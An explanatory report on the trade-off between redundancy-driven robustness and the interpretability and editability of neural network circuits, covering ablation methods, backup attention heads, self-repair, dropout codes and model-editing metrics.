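# Redundancy in neural networks: the trade-off between robustness and interpretable, editable circuits

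## What do redundancy, robustness, interpretability and editability mean in a neural network?

A neural network is redundant when two or more of its parts can each supply the same function, so losing one part does not necessarily mean losing the function. Engineers design redundancy into aircraft and data centres, but neural networks can acquire it in training without anyone planning it. Duplicate pathways may keep a network working when a chip fails or an input arrives garbled. They may also leave researchers with no single mechanism that explains a behaviour, and no single place to change when the behaviour is wrong. How far robustness requires giving up interpretability and editability is an empirical question, and it is hard to discuss while "robust" and "redundant" each have several meanings.

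### The parts of a transformer

Most of the evidence comes from transformer language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them, and the running total is called the residual stream. Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model that Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) study in *MicroLens*, has 34 layers and a vector of 2,560 numbers for each token.

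Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers both add to the stream. An attention head moves information between tokens. It scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and adds a weighted mix of information from those tokens. An MLP layer works on one token at a time. It contains thousands of neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the stream and adds its own fixed vector, scaled by the strength of the response. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the stream as a shared communication channel. Because components only add to it, a head in layer 3 can influence any later component directly, without going through layer 4, so the network can carry out the same function through several routes.

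At the top, the model converts the last token's vector into a score for every word in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the word with the highest logit is the most probable next word. Because the stream is a sum, the logit is a sum too. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, a single-author preprint, writes the components' share of it as

$$N = \sum_u a_u \,(c_u \cdot r_t)$$

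where $a_u$ is how strongly component $u$ fires, $c_u$ is the vector it adds, and $r_t$ is the direction in the stream that raises the logit of word $t$. The terms carry signs, and most of them cancel. Across eighteen models, the contributions pushing away from the predicted word came to a median of seven times the net contribution towards it. How many components "take part" in a prediction thus depends on the accounting: thousands if one counts by absolute size, dozens if one counts by what survives the cancelling.

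### Features, circuits and ablation

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this token opens a quotation". Researchers usually look for features as directions in the space of activations (the numbers a network computes while running). Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the field has no settled definition of a feature. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce a given behaviour.

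Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while holding nearly all the weights at zero, then looked for the part of the network that closes a string with the right quotation mark. In one model, this part had 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough to follow in full. In the first MLP layer, one neuron activates on any opening quote, and a second is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output to find the opening quote and copies the second's to the end of the text, where it raises the logit of the matching mark.

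Ablation tests a claim like this by replacing a component's output with something else to see what changes. Suppose a head outputs 10 after a double quote and 8 after a single one.

- Zero ablation sets the output to 0. It wipes out the difference between 10 and 8, which carries the information, and also the common level of about 9, which later layers may need for other reasons.
- Mean ablation sets the output to 9, the average over some collection of inputs. The common level stays and the information goes.
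- Resample ablation takes the output from another input. If that input had a single quote, the head now outputs 8, and the model should close the string with the wrong mark.

The choice of replacement can affect the result. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) repeats a warning from earlier work that zero is an arbitrary value and can push a network into states far from those it normally occupies. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) leans towards resampling, because every replacement is then a state the network really produces. A head's measured importance is therefore always relative to a particular replacement, and zero ablation may overstate it. However, Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they repeated their zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation.

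### Redundancy and its look-alikes

The simplest case of redundancy is a pair of identical attention heads, either of which could alone raise the correct answer's logit enough for the network to choose that answer. The network still answers correctly if one head is removed, but not if both are.

Degeneracy, a term from biology, is redundancy between parts that differ in structure and also do other things. For example, a head that copies the opening quote and a neuron that responds to the style of the surrounding code might both favour the same closing mark, while each also has jobs the other lacks. In *Notes on Degeneracy and Robustness*, Dey and Marchetti (2025) use structure to distinguish identical backups in communication networks from dissimilar elements that can perform the same task. In *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, Paclet and Duprat (2026) use behaviour instead, because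 exact copies succeed and fail together in all conditions, whereas degenerate parts behave differently in some. (They keep "redundancy" for interchangeable parts only, but here it covers both cases.) Their example is a pair of circuits in the crab's stomach that did the same job at baseline, diverged under one perturbation and stayed indistinguishable under another. Testing in a single setting therefore cannot distinguish degenerate parts from exact copies, and a head that covers for another on one set of prompts may well fail to do so on the next.

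Paclet and Duprat also restate a measure of overlap from earlier work in neuroscience:

$$R = \sum_i I(X_i;O) - I(X;O)$$

Here $I(X_i;O)$ is the information that component $i$ carries about the output $O$, measured by injecting noise into that component, and $I(X;O)$ is the information that all the components carry jointly. If two heads carry one bit each but only one bit jointly, $R$ is one bit, and if they carry two bits jointly, $R$ is zero. Some information exists only in the combination of components and lowers $R$, so $R$ can be zero even when the components carry overlapping information.

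In superposition, which is nearly the reverse of redundancy, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes a tiny network trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present, the network gave one dimension to each of the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, such networks could store more features than they had dimensions. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), this works because rare features seldom occur together and the network can tolerate some interference when they do. Superposition doesn't require a second copy of any feature, and damage to one dimension can harm several features at once. In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues left open whether superposition is a true account of large models or only a useful one.

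A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Superposition is a possible cause of polysemanticity, but the terms aren't synonyms. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) reports, from earlier work, that superposition in toy models can produce neurons with a single meaning as well as neurons with many. Polysemanticity also doesn't imply redundancy, because a neuron that responds to four features may be the only part of the network that responds to any of them.

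Other parameters are merely spare. Training left many dead neurons in the networks of Gao and colleagues, and a neuron that never fires can be removed without any loss. A test that removes one component at a time cannot distinguish a dead neuron from a member of a redundant pair. Removing components together can, because the function fails when both members of a redundant pair are removed, while removing any number of dead neurons has no effect. Spare capacity is useful for editing. Oskin wrote an association that a model lacked into one spare unit, which moved the target word from rank 578 to rank 1 and raised the loss on held-out text by a quarter of one percent.

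### Four kinds of disturbance

Robustness is how little a network's behaviour worsens under a disturbance, so the term is vague unless the disturbance is specified. Four kinds of disturbance are relevant here.

Random hardware faults affect the machine, as when one bit of a stored weight flips in memory or a processor returns a wrong value. Noise and corruption affect the input, as with typing errors, static on a recording or rain on a camera lens, and like hardware faults they are not targeted.

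An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered on purpose to cause an error. Gao and colleagues built one using their understanding of a circuit. Their model estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. When they put unmatched open brackets in a code comment, the model closed a flat list as if it were nested. The last kind is a deliberate change to weights or activations, as when an engineer corrects a fact or an experimenter ablates a head.

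Results about one kind of robustness don't automatically apply to another. For example, if a network has two exact copies of a component, the second can compensate when the first fails, but an input that fools one fools both. Deliberate edits differ in another way, because the person disturbing the network may be its owner, and robustness then makes the intended change harder. The argument for a trade-off starts from that observation.

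### Tests for interpretability and editability

In this report, "interpretable" means that researchers have found a circuit that is both sufficient and necessary for a behaviour. To test sufficiency, Gao and colleagues freeze everything outside the circuit at its mean value and check that the network still performs the task. To test necessity, they ablate only the circuit and check that performance collapses. Sharkey and colleagues use a broader standard. They count any knowledge of mechanisms as understanding if it lets researchers predict behaviour or reach some other practical goal. The narrower definition leaves out much of what people hope for from interpretability, but an experiment can settle whether a circuit meets it.

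Redundancy complicates this definition. If a network holds two complete copies of a mechanism, each copy is sufficient but neither is necessary, so a correctly identified copy still fails the necessity test. The circuit has to include both copies to pass. Self-repair, in which later components change their output after an ablation and partly make up for the loss, makes the necessity test even harder to interpret.

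Editability is how reliably a change to chosen components alters the intended behaviour in every context without affecting anything else. *ALOE* (Li, Xu and Xu, 2026) uses the three standard criteria for edits to a model's factual knowledge. Efficacy means the model gives the new answer to the original request. Generalisation means it also does so when the request is reworded. Locality means unrelated behaviour stays the same. For example, after an edit to someone's birthplace, the model should give the new birthplace however the question is worded, and its answer about that person's employer should not change.

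An edit can do well on one criterion and badly on another. ALOE, the editing method that Li and colleagues propose, scored at least 0.955 on efficacy and 0.981 on locality (out of 1) after hundreds of edits to models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, but no more than 0.472 on generalisation. ROME, a 2022 method that writes facts into an MLP layer, was tested on one of the same models, Qwen3-8B. Its edits carried over to between 57% and 90% of rewordings, but its locality was 0.20 or lower. Oskin's preprint treats editability as a trade-off because any edit can be made to take hold by pushing hard enough, or made harmless by pushing gently enough. An efficacy score is therefore of little use without locality and generalisation scores.

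### Readable but not editable, and the reverse

It would be natural to expect that finding a mechanism tells you where to edit. Often it doesn't.

Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma-3-4B-it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and looked for the unstated middle step with a lens, a tool that translates intermediate vectors into words. "Texas" appeared at the token "Dallas" and again at the final token. They then replaced the state with another one in the vectors at each position. Over 40 pairs of American examples, the swap at the city token produced the new state's capital 92% of the time. The swap at the final token did so at most 8% of the time, although the state was clearly readable there through the lens. The model computes the capital from the first copy, and the second has little or no part in that step. This result covers one small model and one prompt format,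 and being able to read a concept through a lens is weaker evidence than a tested circuit.

Even a circuit that has been tested may not be specific to its task. Li and Subramani extracted circuits of attention heads and MLP layers for six tasks in five models, and most were necessary for their tasks. But ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits under one method of finding circuits, and by 5.4 points more under the other. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLP layers, so editing one to change a single behaviour is likely to disturb other behaviours and fail on locality.

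The reverse case is, if anything, better documented. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested whether causal tracing, a way of finding the layers that matter for recalling a fact, predicts where an edit to that fact will succeed. The tracing results explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation in success beyond what the choice of layer explained. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied a model with 1,024 attention heads. They picked the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones and trained the best edit they could find at those heads. This made the model about as truthful as retraining with no restriction on which heads could change. Training an edit at 16 randomly chosen heads often worked just as well. Of 24 single heads drawn at random, five were each enough on their own, and none of the five had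 stood out beforehand.

Those edits steered a broad tendency, and the main score combined truthfulness with informativeness, so the result provides little evidence about locality. Still, it is unsurprising, because every head adds to the same residual stream, and a head that had no part in a behaviour can therefore add a signal that later layers respond to. An edit of this kind may outweigh the original mechanism but leave it in place, where a differently worded question could still activate it.

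## Why might the duplication that protects a network also make it hard to edit?

Duplication should make it more likely that an edit leaves the old mechanism working, because every extra component that can supply a function is one more that an engineer can miss. The argument for a trade-off has four premises:

1. Components sometimes fail or give a wrong output.
2. A function survives the failure of a component only if another component can supply it.
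3. To remove or change a function, an editor has to deal with every component that can supply it.
4. The more of these components there are, the more likely the editor is to miss one.

If all four hold, whatever makes a network more robust to faults also makes it less editable.

The first two premises are fairly safe, and trained networks do seem to contain components that duplicate one another. *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (Bi, Zhu and Calhoun, 2025) reviews findings from 2022 and 2023 that wide networks form groups of nearly identical neurons, and that a random subset of a layer's neurons does almost as well as the whole layer on later tasks. The third and fourth premises are more doubtful. The third holds strictly if the aim is to delete a capability everywhere, but less strictly if the aim is to replace one answer with another, since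 the new answer only has to outweigh the old one.

### The arithmetic of copies

Suppose a network has $k$ copies of a mechanism and any one of them is enough. If each copy fails independently with probability $p$, the network loses the function with probability $p^k$. If an editor finds and disables each copy with probability $q$, also independently, removal succeeds with probability $q^k$. With $p = 0.1$ and $q = 0.8$:

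| Copies | Chance that faults destroy the function | Chance that removal succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 80% |
| 2 | 1% | 64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 51% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 33% |

Each extra copy divides the risk of loss by ten and reduces the editor's chance of removal by only a fifth, so duplication looks favorable in relative terms. It looks much worse in percentage points. The second copy reduces the risk of loss by 9 points and the chance of removal by 16. The third reduces the risk of loss by less than 1 point and the chance of removal by another 13. To get back to 80% with three copies, the editor would have to find each one with probability 0.93.

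All of this holds only if the copies are independent, the editor has to search for them, and they have no common source that the editor could change instead.

### Copies that fail together

The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, asked how a machine could give dependable answers when its parts were undependable. (These were lectures, and they appeared in print in 1956.) His first method was to feed the same data to three identical machines and accept the majority's answer. If each machine is wrong with probability $\eta$ and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

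$$3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3$$

which is 2.8% when $\eta$ is 10% and the voting device is perfect. The table gives 0.1% for three copies because it assumes that a failed copy falls silent, in which case one working copy is enough. When failed copies give wrong answers instead, it takes two good ones to outvote a bad one.

To get a new answer from three voting copies, an editor only needs to rewrite two of them. At $q = 0.8$, the chance of success is 90%, compared with 80% for a single copy. A transformer's residual stream is somewhere between the two cases because it adds its components' outputs together. One surviving copy may be enough to preserve an old capability, but when an edit replaces an answer, the edited copies only have to outweigh the unedited ones. The trade-off should therefore be more severe for deletion than for replacement.

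Von Neumann's upper bound on the error grows at every step unless the errors are independent. Even when they are, the voting devices themselves make errors, and the method works only if each device errs less than one time in six. If they err 8% of the time, the error of the whole system settles at about 10%. A machine's output also can't be more reliable than the final component, which delivers it.

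To get past that limit, von Neumann replaced every wire with a bundle of wires and took the state of a large majority of them as the bundle's state. With parts that fail 0.5% of the time, he estimated that a bundle of 1,000 wires would malfunction in 2.7% of operations and a bundle of 5,000 in about four per million. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. The method also requires shuffling the wires between stages, because correlated errors can build up instead of cancelling. Von Neumann called his assumption of a constant error rate "unrealistic", and Warren McCulloch, a pioneer of neural network theory, recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that he was unhappy with the result, because it required better neurons than he could expect in real brains.

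A small correlation between failures can undo most of the benefit of copying. Suppose each copy still fails 10% of the time, but one of those ten percentage points comes from a cause that hits all the copies at once. With three copies, the risk of losing them all is then 1.1% instead of 0.1%, and adding more copies can't bring it below 1%.

Components of a trained network share at least one cause, their training data. In *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, Mori and Mignacco (2025) analyzed mathematically how two hidden units learn, from noisy labels, a rule that one unit could express. Each unit's weights end up as the correct rule plus an error. Because the units train on the same examples, their errors are similar, and averaging the units doesn't cancel them. Dropout, a training method that switches off a random selection of units at each step, made the errors less alike, and the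 pair did better even though each unit learned the rule less well. The theory covers two-layer networks, but it gives a reason to doubt that copies in larger networks are independent by default.

Copies stored in separate parts of a chip can still protect against a random bit flip, though not against a fault in hardware that they share. Exact copies give almost no protection against adversarial inputs, because an input that fools one fools them all. Correlation makes editing easier, since a search method that finds one copy should also find the others. The chance of removing every copy therefore stays close to 80%, however many there are. This makes the trade-off weakest when the copies are exact.

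### Parts that differ

Degenerate parts make the trade-off stronger, because they are less likely to fail together and harder to find together. Edelman and Gally (2001) did much to popularize the term in biology with *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, which argued that degeneracy is ubiquitous in living things and is both necessary for natural selection and an inevitable outcome of it. According to *Multistability and metastability*, their evidence ranged from the genetic code to social communication. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* explains that in the genetic code, several different codons (three-letter units) can stand for the same amino acid.

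*Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a paper on the immune system, contrasts a boat that has two engines with a boat that has sails and oars. Bad fuel would stop both engines, but the crew of the second boat could still row if there were no wind. *Networked buffering* argues more generally that identical parts protect only against a very specific type of variation, such as the failure of one part or a demand for more of the same output.

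The review *Degeneracy* notes that degeneracy stabilises many traits but that its total contribution to life's robustness is unknown. Edelman and Gally's claim that degeneracy is inevitable is about natural selection, so applying it to networks that learn by gradually adjusting their weights would need a separate argument.

A network whose spare parts are degenerate should survive a wider range of faults. It may also resist some adversarial inputs, provided that an input that fools one part doesn't fool the other. But it is harder to edit, because finding one part no longer gives the editor a template for finding the rest. Each part also does other work, so disabling it is likely to damage locality. Failed edits are harder to notice, too. If the editor misses an exact copy, the behaviour visibly persists, whereas an edit that misses a degenerate part may pass every test on one kind of prompt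 and fail on another.

### Editors who know where to look

Premise 4 assumes that the editor has to search. An editor with a complete map has $q = 1$, and $1^k$ is 1 for any number of copies. Designed redundancy usually comes with such a map. Von Neumann's diagrams label each of the three machines, so a technician who wanted to change their function would change all three. Computer memory can even store three copies of a weight behind a single address, so that it tolerates a bit flip in any one copy and a single write instruction updates them all.

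A map of the redundant parts makes editing easier without altering the network, so its protection against faults and its response to adversarial inputs stay the same. This suggests that the obstacle to editing is undocumented redundancy, which is the kind that training produces. But even a perfect map would only help the editor find the parts. If they are degenerate, the editor still has to change one of their jobs without disturbing the others.

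The editor may also be able to change something that all the copies depend on. Suppose three attention heads each help to close a string with the right quotation mark, and all read the type of mark from the same neuron in an earlier layer. Rewriting that neuron changes what all three heads do. The chance of a successful edit is then the chance of finding one neuron, or 80%, regardless of the number of heads.

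But the neuron is also a single point of failure. If it fails 10% of the time, the network loses the function at least 10% of the time, and the three heads add almost no protection. An adversarial input that corrupts the neuron's signal would also mislead all three heads. A shared component at the end of the pathway creates the same problem, like the final part that limited von Neumann's machines. A shared site therefore makes the network easier to edit largely by making it less robust. Such a network can be both editable and robust only if something else protects the shared site, such as memory that keeps three copies of its weights.

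### Why a code that survives dropout is redundant

So far the copies have been whole mechanisms, but a network can also be redundant at a finer grain, with each piece of information spread over many neurons. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, treat each layer as a communication channel and dropout as noise on the line. Let $C$ be the most information that a layer can carry without dropout, and let $D$ be the fraction of neurons that dropout sets to zero. A dense code with no redundancy loses a fraction $D$ of its information at the first layer, the same fraction of what remains at the second, and so on. After $N$ layers the capacity is about

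$$C(1-D)^N$$

With a dropout rate of 20% and ten layers, only 11% is left. A code with error correction suffers the loss only once, and its capacity is about

$$C(1-D)$$

or 80% at any depth.

The proof compares dropout to an erasure channel, a standard model of a line that sometimes delivers a blank in place of a symbol. Suppose a neuron can take many values and the code never uses zero. A zero then always means that dropout has erased the neuron, and every other value is correct. Excluding one value out of many barely reduces the information the neuron can carry. Each neuron's value gets through with probability $1-D$, so on average the layer delivers a fraction $1-D$ of its information. No code can do better, because replacing every blank with a zero turns an erasure channel into dropout. Dropout's capacity therefore can't exceed that of the erasure channel, which is known to be $C(1-D)$.

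This is an upper limit, and only a redundant code can approach it reliably. An erased value is lost unless other neurons in the layer carry information about it. The surviving neurons must carry enough information for the next layer to reconstruct the message and encode it again before the next round of erasures. Von Neumann put "restoring organs" between the stages of his machines for much the same purpose.

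Such codes tend to be polysemantic because mixing quantities can protect them with fewer neurons than duplicating them. Suppose a layer has to carry two quantities, $a$ and $b$, and survive the loss of any one neuron. It could use four neurons holding $a$, $a$, $b$ and $b$, or three holding $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, since any two of these determine the third. In the three-neuron code, one neuron responds to both quantities. Marshall and Kirchner compare polysemantic codes with a code that has exactly one neuron per feature, which loses a feature whenever dropout hits its neuron. Plain duplication would also protect against dropout if there were enough neurons.

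The mixed code is also awkward to edit. Deleting the neuron for $a$ doesn't remove $a$ from the network, because a later layer can still recover it by subtracting $b$ from $a+b$. Deleting the sum neuron as well removes $a$, but it leaves the unrelated quantity $b$ without a backup. A test of the network's ordinary behaviour wouldn't reveal that $b$ had become more fragile.

Marshall and Kirchner's own experiments were small. They trained a very deep network to preserve its input under dropout, and the information avoided the exponential decay from layer to layer that would occur without error correction. In a network that compresses and reconstructs images, higher dropout rates generally concentrated activity in fewer directions, a sign of redundancy.

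Marshall and Kirchner's results are less discouraging for interpretability than the argument so far. In the image network, random combinations of neurons explained more of the variation in the input as dropout increased. They also suspect that the hardest codes to interpret are the densest ones, which have no redundancy. They give the example of a network that computes $g^x \bmod p$ and keeps only the result. Anyone who could quickly recover $x$ from its final layer could solve the discrete logarithm problem, which cryptographers believe to be infeasible for suitable numbers. So redundancy may obscure the role of single neurons while making a layer easier to read as a whole, though Marshall and Kirchner leave this open.

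### An experiment on dropout and features

If redundancy uses up capacity, a network trained with dropout should have room for fewer features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested how the number of features changes with dropout in very small networks. Each input had twelve data bits, divided into three groups of four, and three more numbers that indicated which group to use. The network had to report whether that group contained an odd number of ones. The networks had a single hidden layer of 16 to 128 neurons (up to 256 in an appendix), and the dropout rate ran from 0 to 0.9.

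To count features, Bereska and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on each hidden layer. This is a second network that re-expresses the layer's activity in terms of a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They measured each feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation and computed

$$F = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

which they call the number of effective features. Four features with equal shares give $F = 4$. If one of the four takes 97% of the activation and the others take 1% each, $F$ is only about 1.2.

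Raising the dropout rate steadily reduced the number of effective features, by up to half. Narrow networks lost features more sharply than wide ones. Bereska and colleagues suggest that dropout forces each feature to occupy several neurons, which uses up capacity, so the network drops its less essential features. This would reconcile their finding with Marshall and Kirchner's. Dropout can make neurons more polysemantic and still reduce superposition, because the layer holds fewer features and spreads each across more neurons. Someone editing the network would then have fewer features to understand but more neurons to change for each one.

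Mori and Mignacco's equations offer some indirect support. In the case they analysed, with a small learning rate and as many hidden units as the target rule has parts, the units specialise only if the dropout rate is below a critical value. Above it, every unit continues to overlap equally with every part of the rule, so an editor could not single out any unit as responsible for one part.

The redundancy explanation is still a hypothesis. Accuracy fell along with the number of features, so the networks may have had fewer features simply because they had learned less of the task. Counting how many neurons carry each feature at each dropout rate would help to separate the two explanations. The size of the effect is also inconclusive. At a dropout rate of 0.9, the formula $C(1-D)$ leaves a tenth of the capacity, but the feature count never fell by much more than half. The theory could still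 hold if the networks started with spare capacity, which would also explain why the wide ones were less sensitive, but the formula alone can't predict the feature count.

The count also depends on how well the sparse autoencoder works. Bereska and colleagues describe the dropout result as preliminary, and their main experiments concern adversarial training. None of these small networks were language models, so the result does not show whether dropout causes language models to develop backup attention heads.

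## What takes over when a component is removed, and what does that do to explanations?

Language models develop backup attention heads. When researchers remove the heads that normally produce an answer, later heads often take over part of their role, so the output changes much less than expected. This self-repair makes it hard to judge a component's importance, because the effect of removing it can differ greatly from what it normally contributes.

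### Direct effects, total effects and self-repair

A component's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the logit of the correct word while every other component keeps its normal value. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can calculate direct effects from a single normal run. A component's total effect is the change in that logit when researchers ablate the component and let later components change in response.

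*The Hydra Effect*, which a Google DeepMind team published in 2023, found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most layers of a language model. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because removing a component takes away its own contribution and may also disrupt later components that depend on it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use the gap between the two as their measure:

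$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 logits. After resample ablation, the substituted output contributes roughly nothing, so the direct effect falls by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$, and later components have made up three fifths of the loss. If the logit fell by 0.7, the result would be −0.2. Rushing and Nanda call that downstream breakage, because the later components perform worse without the head.

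This measure works only for components that contribute directly to the answer. A head that mainly passes information to other heads has almost no direct effect to restore, so the formula can't show whether it has a backup.

### Eight backups in GPT-2 small

The best-documented backups are for a task called indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three heads, known as name movers, attend from the end of the sentence to "Mary" and copy the name forward, which raises its logit. The researchers who mapped this circuit in 2022 also found eight heads that copied the name much more strongly once the name movers were removed.

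*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how backup heads take over when the name mover heads are removed. The margin (the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John") averages 2.57 in the intact model. Removing all three name movers lowers it by only 0.28, to 2.29, so someone who judged these heads by ablation alone would conclude that they hardly matter. But the same removal raises the combined direct contribution of the eight backup heads from 0.57 to 1.68.

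To check that this rise made up for the loss, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again but froze the backups at their normal outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.57, about half of the 1.11 the backups had added, so other components probably compensated when the backups couldn't.

Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Giving each head a fixed importance can't explain this result, because the separate effects would then add up to the combined effect. We would expect the extra damage if the heads were redundant.

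### Finding backups that look idle

Researchers usually find a circuit by ablating components one at a time in an intact model, or by estimating from gradients what such ablations would do. Gong and colleagues prove that this can miss a backup completely. Their proof uses a small example. Let $q$ be 1 when the primary component is present and 0 when it is gone, let $b$ be 1 when the backup is working and 0 when it isn't, and let the model's logits be

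$$z = z_{\text{base}} + [\,q + (1-q)\,b\,]\,w$$

where $w$ is the push towards the right answer. While the primary is present, the bracket equals 1 whatever the backup does. Removing the backup changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to $b$ is zero. A component that has no connection to the task has exactly the same record. Once the primary is gone, the bracket equals $b$, and the answer depends entirely on the backup. No score based on each component's own behaviour in the intact model can therefore distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

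Their remedy, conditional co-ablation, measures how much the output changes when each candidate is ablated, both in the intact model and after the primary components have been removed. The score is the second change minus the first. A head that becomes important only after the removal scores high, while one that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, however important it is.

On the GPT-2 small circuit, the method ranked the eight known backups above other heads with an AUC of 0.941. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5.) The best score based on the intact model reached 0.665, presumably better than guessing because real backups aren't fully dormant. These eight already contributed 0.57 before any heads were removed. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage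 at similar depths, the AUC was only about 0.40. The method was therefore detecting backups for the original three heads, not just heads that react to any damage.

Only 8 of the 141 candidates are backups, so an AUC of 0.941 still leaves many false positives. Average precision, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, was 0.557, compared with 0.098 for the best score from the intact model.

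Adding the eight top-ranked heads also made the circuit a better explanation. Gong and colleagues kept only a circuit's heads active, removed the name movers, and compared the change in the margin with the change that the same removal causes in the full model. They call the gap the circuit's incompleteness. It was 0.47 for the circuit without backups, 0.24 with the eight heads added, and 0.30 for the circuit that researchers had documented by hand. A simpler method, which ranked heads only by their effect after the removal, reduced the gap to 0.18, but it did so by picking heads that matter for many things. Removing those heads disturbed the model's output on unrelated text about three times as much as removing the original eight.

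The method only works if the analyst already knows the primary components. Outside the circuit that researchers know best, its scores are also a weak guide to which heads do the repairing. In tests on four types of heads whose backups nobody had labelled in advance, the scores agreed with the measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

### How much of the loss comes back

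*The Hydra Effect* tested a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, much larger than GPT-2 small, on 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". The team ablated one layer at a time and recorded how every later layer's direct effect changed. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Compensation was strongest when middle layers were ablated, with later layers restoring about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variation in how much later layers compensated.

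Self-repair is much less regular for single heads on ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads across a million tokens of training data in several models, including the Pythia family of open models. On average, the models partly compensated for the loss of many later-layer heads. For the same head, compensation ranged from almost none on some tokens to so much on others that the model did better without the head. For some heads with a substantial direct effect, that effect had no clear relation to what the model lost when the head was removed. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

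Circuit searches can still work when repair is incomplete. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so a search should find them even if ablation understates their importance by half. It is more likely to misjudge components near the cut-off. *The Hydra Effect* expresses more concern about automated searches, which remove components in order of their total effect. A component whose loss is largely repaired would rank low even though the intact model relies on it.

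### Backups, erasure and rescaling

The self-repair formula counts anything that keeps the logit up. Only some of that is redundancy.

Backup heads are redundant in the full sense because they supply the missing function. In erasure, by contrast, some late MLP neurons and attention heads push down whatever word the model already favours. Suppose a head adds 1 logit to the right answer and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The formula counts the other 0.7 as self-repair, even though no other component has supplied the missing function.

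A few neurons do most of this repair. Rushing and Nanda removed individual heads from Llama-7B, whose last MLP layer has 11,008 neurons. In over 40% of the cases they examined, the neuron that compensated most offset at least 10% of the loss. The neurons involved vary from prompt to prompt. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of tokens.

The third mechanism is plain arithmetic. Before a model converts its final vector into logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the division magnifies what is left. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and the head feeds only into this last step, then

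$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the correct word has a logit of 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale produces nearly all of the self-repair in the earlier example, without any other component changing its output. Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as rough. Zero ablation makes the rescaling effect larger because it tends to shorten the vector more than resampling does.

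For editing, the causes of self-repair matter more than its total size. An editor who removes a head and sees a surprisingly small drop may have missed a backup that preserves the capability. If the small drop comes from erasure or rescaling, there is no second mechanism to find. Measured self-repair therefore overstates how redundant a network is and how hard it is to delete a capability.

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) broke down the total repair by source for the task with Mary and John. They removed the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the name in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. Of the 0.97 logits of repair, 0.32 came from "copy-suppression" heads, which normally suppress the retrieved name and did so less after the removal. Another 0.51 came from all the remaining heads and MLP layers, and most of the rest came from normalisation.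 The 0.51 is a net figure that may partly reflect MLP layers erasing less than usual, so true backups may account for half of the repair or less.

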